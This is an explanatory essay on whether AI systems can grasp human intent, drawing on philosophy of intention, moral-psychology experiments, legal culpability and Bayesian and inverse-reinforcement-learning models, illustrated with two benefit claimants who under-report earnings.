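# Whether AI Can Grasp Human Intent, and What Follows for Automated Moral Judgement

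## What intent, behaviour and output mean in this question

Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists all ask whether an AI system can grasp human intent. The question matters in practice because people judge one another partly by what they meant to do, and organisations now use software to help make such judgements or to make them outright. The software receives a record of what a person did, said or wrote, and produces a verdict, a score or a piece of text from it.

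Imagine two people who receive a benefit that shrinks as their earnings rise. Each earned 1,200 euros last month before tax and took home 900. The agency's online form has a box for monthly earnings, meaning earnings before tax, and both type 900. The first claimant thought "earnings" meant the money that reached the bank. The second knew which figure belonged in the box but typed the lower one to get a larger payment. In both cases the agency has the same entry and payslips and makes the same overpayment. Most people would still say the first claimant made a mistake and the second cheated.

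Observable behaviour is anything a person does, says or writes that someone could record, such as typing 900. Evidence is whatever information the judge has, whether the judge is a caseworker or a program. Output is what an AI system produces, such as a fraud score or a letter demanding repayment. AI researchers often call output "behaviour" too, which causes confusion only when someone asks whether behaviour shows intent, because the question could be about the person or the system.

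### What philosophers mean by intention

In *Intention*, the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe (1957) distinguished three uses of the word. People express intentions for the future ("I am going to fill in the form on Friday"), they do things intentionally, and they act with a further intention, as when the second claimant types 900 to get more money. Anscombe identified intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies in a particular sense. *Why ‘Why?’?* (2022) quotes the definition of that sense as one in which "the answer, if positive, gives a reason for acting". A person can reject the question by answering "I did not know I was doing that". That is the first claimant's honest reply if an official asks why they under-reported their income. The second claimant does have a reason, but may not want to disclose it.

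An action has many descriptions, and the person doing it may know of it under only some of them. God and the Good Life's *Anscombe's Intention*, a teaching page, gives the example of someone who intentionally throws a baseball and unintentionally breaks a window. Similarly, the first claimant intentionally typed 900 and unintentionally under-reported in a single act. So we can't say whether an action was intentional without specifying the description.

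Anscombe also arranged such descriptions in a series. In the book's central example, a man moves his arm up and down, which works a pump, which fills a house's water supply, which poisons the people inside. If he means all of it, each later description states an intention he has in doing what the earlier ones describe. The second claimant types 900 to understate earnings, and understates them to draw a larger payment. The first types 900 to report earnings correctly, so the series for that claimant doesn't include understating them.

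The American philosopher Donald Davidson, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) sets out, explained the intention with which someone acts by a pair of states. One is a favourable attitude towards actions with some feature, the other a belief that this action has the feature. The second claimant wants more money and believes that typing 900 will bring it. Davidson also held that the pair must cause the action, because a person can have a reason, do what the reason favours, and still not do it for that reason. Suppose the first claimant is in debt and knows perfectly well that lower figures bring larger payments. Both halves of a reason to cheat are present, and neither had anything to do with the 900 in the box. An investigator who discovers the debt has discovered a reason to cheat, which is a good deal less than discovering that the claimant acted on it.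 (Anscombe, for her part, denied that the link between intention and action is a causal one.)

Davidson's early account left out people who intend something but have not yet acted on it, such as a reviewer who means to write a review but has yet to open the book. Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, started from such cases. On his view, intentions are typically parts of larger plans, which people use to coordinate what they do over time and with each other. A plan can only serve this purpose if its parts fit together and fit what the planner believes about the world. Plans matter for judging intent because they usually call for more than one act. Both claimants may well type their take-home pay again next month, so the agency can learn little from repetition alone, but only the second would have a reason to hide a payslip.

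Philosophers still disagree about whether an intention is a state of mind. Some followers of Anscombe hold that intending to do something is already being on the way to doing it, however slightly. This disagreement matters less for judging people than it might seem to, because on all these accounts the difference between the claimants lies outside their keystrokes, in what each knew, which reason they acted on, or what else they were doing. As a working definition that leaves the dispute open, an intention is what a person is trying to do in acting, including the plan the act belongs to.

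### Motive, desire, side effects and communication

A motive is the reason for which a person has an intention. The second claimant might have the same intention to deceive the agency whether the motive was greed or a wish to pay for a parent's medicine. Legal scholars disagree about how motive and intention relate, and Güver (2024), in *The Unity of Motive*, describes two camps. One holds that intention gives the "what" of an action and motive the "why", with motive as a kind of cause. The other treats a motive as simply a further intention, the end for which the person acted. Güver's test case is Inglis, an English murder case in which a mother gave her comatose son a lethal dose of heroin to end what she took to be his suffering. The court convicted her of murder because she intended to kill him, though her motive was compassion. Güver proposes that a motive is a desire whose satisfaction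 completes what the person set out to do. That would cover both ways of talking, but some motives concern the past, as Anscombe pointed out. A man who kills out of revenge does so because of something that has already happened.

Desire is less constrained than intention. In Bratman's example, someone wants to play basketball today and also wants to finish a paper today. If they know there is time for only one, they can rationally want both but not intend both. A claimant could likewise want extra money for years without ever intending to lie for it.

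Foreseen side effects are harder to classify. If the man at the pump learns that the water is poisoned but keeps pumping because he is paid to and does not care about the rest, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry concludes that he poisons the household intentionally even though he did not intend to. The equivalent in the benefits example is a claimant who wants to be done with the form and enters the figure from the only payslip within reach, knowing that an overpayment will follow. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick would have been stricter, since he holds in the extracts collected as *Sigwick on Motive and Intention* that people also choose the unwanted effects that come with what they want. Jeremy Bentham used a halfway term for such effects, calling them "obliquely" intentional.

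Bratman used a different argument to draw the same distinction between doing something intentionally and intending to do it. A player tries two video games at once, one with each hand, aiming at a target in each. The player knows that the machines are linked so that nobody can hit both targets, but trying for both is still a sensible way to win a prize. Suppose the player hits the first target through skill, and so intentionally. If that required an intention to hit the first target, then by symmetry the player also intended to hit the second, and was planning to do two things known to be incompatible. Since the player was not being irrational, Bratman concluded that people can do something intentionally without having intended to do it. Critics reply that it can be rational to have inconsistent intentions in such cases. On either view, "did the claimant intend the overpayment?" may have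 a different answer from "did the claimant cause it intentionally?", so anyone who puts one of these questions to a machine should know which they are asking.

The last related concept is communicative intention. Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, separated "A meant to do so-and-so", which is about plans for action, from "A meant something by x", which is about communicating something. A summary by the publisher John Benjamins defines the second roughly as intending an utterance to produce an effect in an audience through the audience's recognition of that intention. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication*, Anne says "I know where the keys are", intending her hearers to come to believe that she knows.

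Both claimants mean the same thing by their entry on the form, that their earnings for the month were 900, and both want the agency to understand it that way. The second also intends to mislead, which works only if the agency fails to recognise that intention. A system could therefore read every sentence in a case file exactly as its writer wished and still miss the intention to mislead, on which the moral judgement depends.

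### What a language model is

Some software that judges people only applies fixed rules to a database, but much of the current argument about grasping intent concerns language models. These are programs that developers train to predict text and then train further to answer and act as the developers want. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes how they work. The model first cuts text into short pieces called tokens ("unhappiness" might become "un", "h" and "appiness") and turns each into a list of numbers. Successive layers of arithmetic then adjust each list according to the surrounding words, so that the numbers for "bat" shift towards sport if "baseball" came earlier. Finally, the model gives a probability to every token that could come next. During training, an automatic procedure compares its predictions with the tokens that actually come next in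 enormous quantities of real text, and changes the model's billions of internal numbers to improve the predictions. Developers then train the model on examples of instructions and good responses, and after that on the preferences of people who rate its answers. Some models also learn to write out intermediate steps before they reply. Developers design the training, but they do not write the rules by which the finished model turns a case file into an answer, so researchers have to experiment on the model to find those rules.

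### Getting to an intention, and having something that stands for it

Anscombe compared a shopper's list with the list a detective makes while following the shopper. If the shopper's list doesn't match the basket, the shopper changes what is in the basket. The detective changes the list instead, as Thompson (1998) explains in *Intention*. An AI system that judges people is in the detective's position. It starts from the basket, so even a perfect inventory will include a wrong tin that the shopper picked up by accident.

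People often confuse two questions: whether a system can infer a person's intention from their behaviour, and whether anything inside the system represents that intention when it produces its output. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP searches a table of past measurements, while EQUATION calculates the distance from Newton's laws, ignoring air friction. In the example, LOOK-UP scores 83% on a test and EQUATION scores 76%, but only EQUATION contains anything that corresponds to how distance depends on time.

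A fraud detector could work like LOOK-UP, storing thousands of old cases with the investigators' conclusions and returning the conclusion from the nearest match. It could be right most of the time without representing what a claimant was trying to do. Conversely, a system might carry information about a claimant's intention that never affects its verdict. Chen and colleagues mention a similar case, a person whose brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation but who commonly misapplies it.

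### Tracking, representing and understanding intent

"Grasping" an intention can mean at least three things, and an argument for one often doesn't support the next. In the weakest sense, a system tracks intent if its answers change correctly when the person's intention changes. Chen and colleagues call this an ability-based notion, and the evidence for it comes from outputs. The tester writes two case files that differ in a single fact. For example, only one might include a message in which a friend tells the claimant, before the form goes in, that the box is for pay before tax. The answer should change between these files, but not when the tester changes only the claimant's name. The cases also have to be new, because a look-up table does well on anything already in the table and fails on the rest, and Chen and colleagues warn that even leading models overfit to commonly used tests. The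 two original claimants can't be used for this test because their files are identical, so a system that gives both the same answer has missed nothing that a human caseworker could have found in them.

A system represents intent when a state inside it carries information about the intention and the system uses that state to produce the answer. High scores are only indirect evidence of this. Chen and colleagues cite a model that predicted taxi routes well although the street map implied by its predictions contained impossible streets. Researchers therefore also examine a model's internal activity, often with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read one piece of information from that activity. In an experiment Keller and Eisenmann report, a probe on a small language model, Llama-3-8B, distinguished true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy. The same method applies to intentions.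 A probe shows only that the information is present. To show that the model uses it, researchers have to alter the internal state and see whether the answer changes as it should.

Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, would already count something close to this as understanding. He requires an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities, has stable links to its target and supports reliable prediction, and he argues that current systems often meet this standard, though they fall short of the scientific ideal. That is a reasonable use of the word, but many people who deny that machines understand intentions mean that a system would have to know what it is to intend something and why it matters. Understanding intent in this strongest sense may involve two further requirements from Chen and colleagues' framework.

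The first of these concerns history. An AI therapist that has learned about a patient called Alex over many sessions seems to understand Alex, not a stranger whose sessions would have left it in exactly the same state. The second concerns experience. A mother who tells her thirteen-year-old daughter that she doesn't know what love is means that the girl hasn't experienced it, even if she knows the word. Perhaps someone who has never tried to do anything, or been tempted to cheat, lacks a similar understanding of intentions.

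Test scores and probes alone cannot settle this. Training records are relevant to the first requirement, but there is no accepted way to measure experience, and philosophers dispute whether understanding requires it. Much of the case for or against must rest on arguments about what understanding is.

Whether an AI system has intentions of its own is a separate question from whether it can grasp human intent. A program could sort honest claimants from dishonest ones without having any aims, and a system with aims could still be very bad at recognising other people's. The two questions are connected only if a system must have intended something itself to understand what intending is.

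## Which moral judgements depend on intent

An agency that only wants its money back can treat the two benefit claimants alike, because both received the same overpayment, but if it wants to prosecute, it has to know which of them was cheating. Similarly, some moral judgements depend on what a person meant and others hardly do. Ordinary people, courts and philosophers don't all agree on which judgements depend on intent.

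### The poisoned coffee

Psychologists usually study this by crossing two intentions with two outcomes. Cushman (2015) calls this design the workhorse of the field in *Deconstructing intent to reconstruct morality*. For *Psychopathy Increases Perceived Moral Permissibility of Accidents*, Young, Koenigs and colleagues gave prisoners in Wisconsin a story in which Grace is touring a chemical plant with a friend, who asks for sugar in her coffee. Grace finds a container of white powder by the machine and stirs some in. The label reads either "sugar" or "toxic", and Grace believes it. The powder is either sugar or a deadly poison that a scientist left behind. The table gives the average ratings from 25 of the prisoners across 48 such stories, on a scale from 1 (morally forbidden) to 7 (morally permissible).

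| | It is poison and the friend dies | It is sugar and the friend is fine |
|---|---|---|
| **Grace thinks it is poison** | Intentional harm: 1.40 | Attempted harm: 2.41 |
| **Grace thinks it is sugar** | Accidental harm: 3.84 | Neutral act: 6.02 |

Grace's belief affects the rating more than the outcome does. An innocent belief raises the rating by about 2.4 points when the friend dies and by 3.6 when the friend survives. The outcome still matters, since a Grace who thinks she is adding sugar is rated more than two points lower if her friend dies, even though nothing about her or what she did has changed. The researchers also tell participants outright what Grace believes, so they don't have to infer it from her actions.

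The coffee story doesn't state what Grace wants. In *Crime and punishment*, Cushman (2008) varied belief and desire separately. In one of eight settings, Jenny is welding with a partner in a sculpture class. The versions differ in whether she wants to burn her partner's hand, whether she thinks the heat will travel down the metal, and whether the partner gets burned or happens to let go in time. Cushman asked four groups of 160 people a different question each about such stories, and calculated how much of the variation in the average answers each factor explained.

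| Question | Belief | Desire | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong was it? | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Was it permissible or forbidden? | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| How much blame is deserved? | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| How much punishment is deserved? | 38% | 30% | 20% |

Judgements of wrongness and permissibility depended almost entirely on Jenny's state of mind, while judgements of blame and punishment also depended on whether anyone got hurt. The exact share due to each factor is specific to these stories, where the harm was often an injury such as a burned hand or a broken ankle, and a worse injury might have mattered more.

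In a follow-up, Jenny again tries to burn her partner and fails, but this time the partner picks up a different piece of hot metal and gets burned anyway. People assigned Jenny less blame and punishment than when nobody was burned. Cushman proposes that two processes compete. In one, people start from a harm and look for whoever caused it, and in the other, they start from an action and consider the mental state behind it. When the partner is burned, people see that Jenny didn't cause it, and this makes them somewhat more lenient about her failed attempt. When nobody is burned, they have no harm to trace, so they judge her by her bad intention.

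### Noticing an intention and giving it weight

People can recognise an intention but give it little weight in a moral judgement. In *Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Impairs Judgment of Harmful Intent*, Young, Bechara and colleagues (2010) compared nine patients with damage to a region at the front of the brain that helps to produce emotional responses with seven patients who had damage elsewhere and eight healthy people. The nine patients with frontal damage rated failed attempts to harm as more permissible than either comparison group did, and every one of them rated failed attempts as more permissible than accidents. The groups didn't differ on the other three kinds of story. The nine patients still rated a failed poisoning as worse than innocently serving coffee, which shows that they had registered the intention. The researchers suggest that the thought of someone intending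 harm no longer triggered the usual emotion, though they didn't measure emotion during the task.

The Wisconsin study instead found a difference in ratings of accidents. Its 20 psychopathic prisoners gave accidents an average of 4.63, against 3.84 from the 25 others, but the two groups rated the other kinds of case almost the same. Young and colleagues attribute the difference to a weaker response to the victim's suffering, which would leave the psychopathic prisoners to judge by Grace's innocent belief. The difference only just reached statistical significance across people, although it appeared in 37 of the 48 stories.

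*Mental states* (Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues, 2026), a review of such research, reports that healthy people's judgements shift too when they are doing a second demanding task. They can still say whether a harm was accidental, but they condemn accidents more harshly than usual. Participants in Los Angeles and rural Ukraine gave more weight to states of mind than participants in eight small-scale societies did, though in every society the weight depended on the story. A judge can therefore go wrong by missing an intention or by giving it the wrong weight. Because people disagree about the right weight, an average human rating records what some group thinks and may not be the correct answer.

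### The law's grades of culpability

Young and Saxe (2011) describe a hunter who fires at a bird and hits his hunting partner. Most people forgive him and the legal penalty is small, whereas a hunter who aims at his partner is a murderer. Criminal lawyers make finer distinctions between accidental and intentional harm. The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 for US states to draw on, has four grades of guilty mind (purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence), and some offences require none of them.

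The 900 euros on the benefits form could fall under any of these. A claimant who types 900 in order to be overpaid acts with purpose. One who copies the nearest payslip, certain that an overpayment will follow, acts with knowledge. One who suspects that the box might mean earnings before tax, but carries on without checking, is reckless. A claimant is negligent if that thought never occurs to them, but a note beside the box explains the rule and any reasonable person would have read it. A claimant who read everything, rang the helpline and got the wrong advice has done nothing culpable, and would be liable only under strict liability, which depends on whether the figure was false, not on why.

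Courts generally punish intentional wrongdoing more than recklessness and recklessness more than negligence, as Kupfer and colleagues note, and they usually don't punish accidents. But exceptions are common. In England, driving over the alcohol limit is an offence whatever the driver thought. A party that breaches a contract is generally liable regardless of intent, and courts have held learner drivers to the standard of qualified ones. The most serious offences usually still require a particular state of mind.

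Lawmakers drop the intent requirement for several reasons, such as protecting vulnerable victims or putting the burden of care on whoever is best placed to prevent the harm. They also drop it because states of mind are hard to prove. For some traffic and building-code offences, the fines are too small to justify the cost of finding out what each offender was thinking. So lawmakers sometimes leave intent out of a rule because establishing it would take too much effort, not because they consider it irrelevant.

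### Carelessness and luck

Negligence fits neither side of the coffee experiment, because a negligent person didn't intend the harm, and the harm alone doesn't make them negligent. *Judging accidental harm* (Margoni and Surian, 2021) defines negligence as acting without due care when one could have foreseen what might happen. Margoni and Surian asked 48 students about Helen, a waitress who accidentally steps on a cradle under a table and hits the baby inside. If Helen knew the baby was there, participants thought she deserved clearly more punishment for moving carelessly than for moving carefully. If she didn't know, her carelessness made almost no difference to the punishment.

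Negligence still concerns the mind, but mostly what is missing from it. Cushman describes it as a failure of planning, which a judge can identify only by comparing a person's planning with the planning they ought to have done. An investigator who knew everything a claimant had thought would still need a standard of reasonable care before calling the claimant negligent.

Perceived carelessness may also explain part of the effect of outcomes on moral judgement. *Moral luck and the roles of outcome and negligence in moral judgments* (Nobes, Panagiotaki and Martin, 2023) describes an experiment in which a driver steers through a pile of leaves. When the pile hid some sticks, 3.1% of participants would have sent her to jail. When it hid two children, 79.8% would have. On Cushman's account, people respond directly to the fact that she caused a terrible harm. Nobes and colleagues suggest instead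 that people often infer from the harm that the driver must have been careless.

They tested this with the story of Peter Garmess, who comes home early, hears noises from his daughter's room and kills the person inside with a baseball bat or a gun. The victim turns out to be either a burglar or the daughter's boyfriend, whom Garmess had never met. The 300 participants rated Garmess as more negligent when he had killed the boyfriend, although his actions and knowledge were the same in both versions. In a second experiment with 241 people and sharper contrasts, the outcome affected judgements of wrongness and blame mainly by changing how negligent Garmess seemed. It also had a strong direct effect on punishment, which is harder to explain by perceived negligence. Cushman's participants weren't told whether Jenny had taken precautions when welding, so some of the 22% that Cushman attributed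 to outcome in judgements of blame may reflect their assumption that she had been careless.

Philosophers call this problem moral luck, a term that Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams made famous in the 1970s. Cushman gives the case of Hal and Peter, who drink beer together on a snowy day and lose control of their cars on the way home. Hal hits a tree and can expect a 250-dollar fine in Massachusetts. Peter hits a young girl and faces two and a half to fifteen years in prison. Nagel thought we ordinarily assume that people should be judged only for what they control. By that principle, the two men deserve the same judgement, yet few people would send Hal to prison for hitting a tree or let Peter off with a fine. Nagel also pointed out that the principle extends beyond outcomes, because people don't control their temperament or the situations that test them either.

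Williams was interested in how such people see themselves. A lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own will feel something that no bystander feels, and we would think less of him if he didn't.

One reply is that a bad result is evidence of carelessness, so we can reasonably judge Peter more harshly. That is true when nobody knows how carefully someone drove. But if we already know that Hal and Peter drove equally badly, the results give us no reason to think Peter was more careless. Someone judging only the wrongness of what they did can ignore whether the car hit a tree or a girl, but a judge passing sentence has to take it into account.

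### The chairman and the environment

In *Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language* (2003), the philosopher Joshua Knobe cast doubt on whether a judge can always establish intention before making a moral judgement. In his story, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will increase profits and also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care about the environment and only wants the profit. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment. Among participants who read this version, 82% said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. Other participants read the same story with "help" in place of "harm", and only 23% said he helped it intentionally, even though in both versions he knew what would happen and didn't care.

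Some researchers think this is a bias, in which people dislike the chairman, want to blame him, and so describe his state of mind in a way that justifies blame. There is independent evidence that blame can work like this. In an experiment that Kupfer and colleagues cite, people attributed worse states of mind to a driver who crashed while speeding home to hide cocaine than to one hiding an anniversary present. But if the bias came from a flash of anger, people with blunted emotional responses should be less prone to it. Young and colleagues (2006) gave Knobe's test to seven patients with ventromedial prefrontal damage and still found the asymmetry. An article in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, treats this as ruling out the emotional explanation. Seven patients is a small sample for that conclusion, and someone can want to assign blame calmly, but the result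 does count against the simplest version of the bias view.

Knobe concludes that moral considerations are part of how people understand minds. The philosopher Richard Holton has suggested why the asymmetry might be sensible. People break a norm intentionally if they know they are breaking it and go ahead, but they follow one intentionally only if they are guided by it, and the chairman who helps the environment is guided only by profit.

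If Knobe or Holton is right, whether the chairman acted intentionally is partly a moral question, so no one can answer it from facts about him alone. But a judge can describe what he knew, wanted and planned without first deciding whether he did wrong, and these are the same in both versions apart from the word "harm" or "help". It is therefore safer to ask whether a claimant knew that the box meant earnings before tax, and whether they were trying to get a larger payment, than to ask whether they "intentionally" caused an overpayment.

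Narrower questions won't make human judges neutral. Kupfer and colleagues also describe a study in which participants, given identical information, attributed more intention to wrongdoers from a rival political or racial group than to wrongdoers from their own.

### Does intention make an act impermissible?

Cushman and Young (2011) report that ordinary people judge a harm more severely when someone uses it as a means to a greater good than when the same harm is a side effect. Philosophers who defend the doctrine of double effect likewise hold that an intended harm can be wrong where a merely foreseen one would be allowed. On this view, a pilot may bomb a munitions factory knowing that civilians nearby will die, but may not bomb the civilians to frighten the enemy into surrender.

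In *Self-Defense* (1991), the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that whether an act is permissible doesn't depend on the intent behind it. Suppose a pilot asks whether it is permissible to bomb a town that has both a munitions factory and a children's hospital. Thomson thought it would be absurd to answer that it all depends on what the pilot intends. The pilot needs to know how much the factory matters to the war, how many children would die and whether there is another way. If the raid is justified, a pilot who relishes the children's deaths is a worse person than one who doesn't, but the raid is still permissible.

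T. M. Scanlon developed the point in *Moral Dimensions* (2008), arguing that whether an act is permissible usually depends on the reasons for and against it, while the agent's own reasons affect what the act means and how others should regard the agent. He allowed two exceptions: intentions can help to predict what someone will do next, and some acts are wrong because of an intention they conceal, such as making a promise with no plan to keep it. The cheating claimant's entry on the form is an exception of the second kind, since typing a false figure is a lie only if the typist believes it is false.

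Defenders of double effect reply that an intention also guides what a person does when circumstances change. A pilot who is aiming at the factory will turn back if it is already in ruins and will welcome news that the hospital is empty, whereas a pilot who is aiming at the children will go looking for them. That is a good reason to care about a pilot's intention, although Thomson could accept this prediction about the pilot's behaviour and still deny that it settles whether this raid is permissible.

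In Cushman's experiments, participants' answers about permissibility depended on states of mind as much as their answers about wrongness did, contrary to Thomson and Scanlon. But belief explained 63% and desire only 21%. Someone who thinks intentions are irrelevant to permissibility could still hold that Jenny may not weld the metal if she believes that it will burn her partner, so only the effect of desire directly conflicts with that view.

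Consequentialists judge acts by their results. Those who look at actual results think Grace does something worse when she accidentally kills her friend than when she tries to and fails. On this view, her intention doesn't affect whether the act was right, but it is still relevant to whether she should be blamed or punished. Blame and punishment also have results, and a Grace who meant to poison someone is far more likely to try again.

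### Sorting the judgements

Some judgements require the judge to establish intent. Fraud usually requires that a person knew a statement was false, or at least didn't care whether it was true, and meant to gain by it. Nobody can be malicious by accident, or attempt murder without meaning to kill. People blame one another for carelessness too, but they can't say how much blame the person who typed 900 deserves until they know whether it was a lie, a gamble or an oversight.

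Other judgements don't depend on intent. An agency needs only arithmetic to decide whether a household's income is below a limit and, usually, how much a claimant must pay back, though some systems waive the debt if the agency caused the mistake. A court can also find a strict liability offence or a breach of contract without considering intent. To decide whether someone was negligent, a judge compares their conduct with what a reasonable person would have done, so the judge needs to know what precautions they took and what they could have foreseen, but not what they were trying to do.

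A decision's name doesn't always show whether it depends on intent. Eligibility can usually be decided from records, but under English housing law a council's duty to house someone depends partly on whether that person became homeless "intentionally", so an official has to decide why they lost their last home. Punishment depends on both the harm and the state of mind of the person who caused it. An agency that demands repayment and adds a penalty for dishonesty is making two judgements, and the payslips can support only the demand for repayment.

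## How far intent can be inferred from behaviour

Before an agency can penalise a claimant for dishonesty, it has to get from an entry on a form to what the claimant was trying to do. Some critics of automated judgement think that no AI system can take this step. Their argument goes like this:

1. A system that judges a person observes only that person's behaviour.
2. The same behaviour fits many different intentions.
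3. So the system cannot know what the person intended.

Premise 2 is true of the two claimants who typed 900, whose files are identical. Premise 1 is roughly true, but a system can also have information about the circumstances, such as how the agency worded the box, and about what other people do in those circumstances. An entry of 900 is more suspicious if the form explains in bold type that earnings means pay before tax.

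The bigger problem is that the conclusion follows only if evidence that fits several explanations can't make one of them more likely than another, which is false. A cough fits both a cold and lung cancer, but a doctor who hears that it has lasted three months and brings up blood has good reason to suspect cancer. The argument does work if knowing means being certain, but courts convict people without being certain. So it matters how much behaviour can change the probabilities of different intentions, and what a system must assume to calculate them.

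### Planning in reverse

A woman walking down a street suddenly pauses, turns and runs the other way. Perhaps she is just erratic, or has changed her mind about where to go, or has posted a letter and is rushing to her next errand. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed that observers choose between such explanations by working out how someone with each goal would plan, and then reasoning backwards. They expressed this with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence:

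P(G | A, E) ∝ P(A | G, E) × P(G | E)

G is a possible goal, A is the actions the observer has seen, and E is the environment, such as the layout of the streets. P(G | E) is the prior, the probability of the goal before the observer sees any actions. P(A | G, E) is the likelihood, the probability that someone with that goal would act this way. P(G | A, E) is the posterior, the probability of the goal given the actions. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the observer multiplies likelihood by prior for each goal, then divides each product by the sum of all the products so that the probabilities add up to 1.

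The likelihood comes from assuming that people act roughly rationally. In Baker and colleagues' mazes, each straight step carries a penalty of 1 and each diagonal step a penalty of √2 until the agent reaches its goal. For each goal, a program gives every possible step a value Q, which is minus the total penalty expected from taking that step and then carrying on to the goal. The probability of a step is proportional to e^(βQ), where β measures how reliably the agent picks the better option. If β is 2, a step with an expected penalty one unit lower is about 7.4 times as likely as the alternative. If β is 0.5, it is about 1.6 times as likely, and if β is 0, the agent moves at random.

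To test the model, the researchers had 16 people at MIT watch 99 short animations of dots, described as aliens, heading for one of three marked goals. Whenever an animation paused, the participants rated how likely each goal was. In some mazes, a wall had a gap that offered a short cut to goal B. When an alien walked around the wall instead, participants took the unused short cut as evidence against B and rated goal A nearly twice as likely, even if the alien's latest steps suited both goals equally well.

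The version of the model that allowed goals to change had a correlation of 0.97 with the average human rating, where 1 is a perfect match. But a rule of thumb based only on the latest move reached 0.96, so most of the animations didn't require reasoning about plans. The rule failed mainly in the mazes with gaps. Another 16 people watched whole journeys and judged what the alien had in mind at an earlier point. Versions with a fixed goal did badly on this task (0.57 and 0.58), while the version with changing goals reached 0.95. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) extended the approach to social goals, such as helping or hindering another agent.

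These correlations measure how well the model matches people's guesses, not whether it is right about an intention. The participants also had a list of the possible goals, and the model assumed that the alien knew the layout of the maze. That last assumption would fail badly in the benefits case, because the claimant is mistaken about what the box means. A model in which everyone's beliefs match the facts can explain the 900 only as a random slip or a deliberate understatement. Baker and colleagues sketched a fuller model that includes beliefs, but didn't build it in that paper.

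### The two claimants in numbers

For the claimants, two explanations, deceit and mistake, take the place of the possible goals. Suppose that of every 1,000 people who enter less than their payslips show, 100 are cheating and 900 have misread the form. The prior probability of deceit is then 10%. These figures are invented to show the arithmetic.

| What the agency learns | Probability if deceitful | Probability if mistaken | Prior for deceit | Posterior for deceit |
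|---|---|---|---|---|
| The entry is take-home pay | 100% | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| The claimant didn't answer a letter | 50% | 40% | 10% | about 12% |
| The claimant under-reported only in the best-paid months | 60% | 5% | 10% | about 57% |
| The same pattern, but deceit is rarer | 60% | 5% | 2% | about 20% |

The discrepancy doesn't help to separate cheats from mistaken claimants, since both produce it. Failing to answer the letter is only weak evidence of cheating. Fifty of the 100 cheats don't reply, but neither do 360 of the 900 mistaken claimants, who might have moved house, been ill or been too frightened to open the letter. Only 50 of the 410 people who don't reply are cheating, yet an automated system in Michigan treated a missing reply as proof of fraud.

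Under-reporting only in the best-paid months is much stronger evidence, because someone who misreads the box should misread it every month. This pattern picks out 60 cheats and 45 mistaken claimants, so the probability of deceit rises to 60 out of 105. If only 20 of the 1,000 people were cheating, it would pick out 12 cheats and 49 mistaken claimants, so most of them would be innocent. For the same reason, it is hard to screen large populations for rare intentions.

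The strength of a piece of evidence depends on how many times more likely it is if someone is cheating than if they are honest. That ratio is 1.25 for ignoring the letter and 12 for the monthly pattern. An investigator who remembers only that half of all cheats ignore letters will think silence is revealing, because they haven't considered how many honest people also ignore them.

These calculations are only as accurate as their figures. An agency can easily count unanswered letters, but to count them separately for cheats and for mistaken claimants, it needs cases where it already knows the claimant's intention. Usually it has only past verdicts. If its investigators used to treat silence as suspicious, people who stayed silent will be common among the recorded cheats, and a program that learns from those records will also count silence as evidence of cheating.

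The list of explanations might also be incomplete. Suppose some employers pay overtime on a separate payslip, which claimants tend to forget. Honest people would then under-report in their best-paid months too. If 20% of mistaken claimants showed the pattern instead of 5%, the posterior probability of deceit would fall from 57% to 25%. A program that considers only deceit and misreading can't correct for this by applying Bayes' rule more carefully, because someone first has to add forgotten overtime to the list.

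### When several goals fit equally well

Machine-learning researchers study a more general version of this problem, called inverse reinforcement learning. A program watches an agent and tries to recover the agent's reward function, which scores how good each action is for the agent in each situation. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, found that a large set of reward functions can make the same observed policy optimal. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that a reward of zero everywhere is always one of them, because every policy is optimal for an agent that has nothing to gain or lose.

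Assuming rough rationality rules out this explanation. If nothing mattered to an alien in an open maze, each of its nine possible moves would be equally likely, and the probability of it taking ten steps straight towards a goal would be about one in 3.5 billion. Ramachandran and Amir used this kind of reasoning to assign each reward function a probability instead of looking for a single answer.

But some ambiguity remains even if the observer knows exactly how often a roughly rational agent takes each action. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show this by counting in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. If there are ten situations with three possible actions in each, the reward function consists of 30 numbers. The probabilities of the three actions must add up to 1, so the observer learns only two independent numbers per situation, or 20 in all. The other ten, which correspond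 to how good it is for the agent to be in each situation, taking the future into account, could be anything. So the observer can't separate what an agent gains now from what it expects to gain later. For example, they can't tell whether someone goes to an evening class because they enjoy it or because they want the job it leads to.

Cao and colleagues proved that an observer can recover an agent's reward function, up to an added constant that does not affect its choices, by watching it pursue the same rewards in sufficiently different environments. Watching it under two different discount factors, which determine how much less a reward counts when it is delayed, also works. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland et al., 2022) gives a condition researchers can use to check whether a given set of environments is enough.

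*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) shows that even unlimited feedback from one environment can leave the reward ambiguous, because the choices available there may never reveal some of the things a person cares about. In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026), the learner itself creates different situations for the other player to learn what that player wants.

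The agency could do something similar by relabelling the box "earnings before tax". The mistaken claimant would then type 1,200, and anyone still typing 900 would no longer have that excuse. But a cautious cheat might also switch to 1,200 for that reason, and the agency would again be unable to tell the two apart. The theorems assume that the observer knows what consequences the agent faces in each environment. For a cheat, one of those consequences is getting caught, and the agency may not know how likely the cheat thinks that is.

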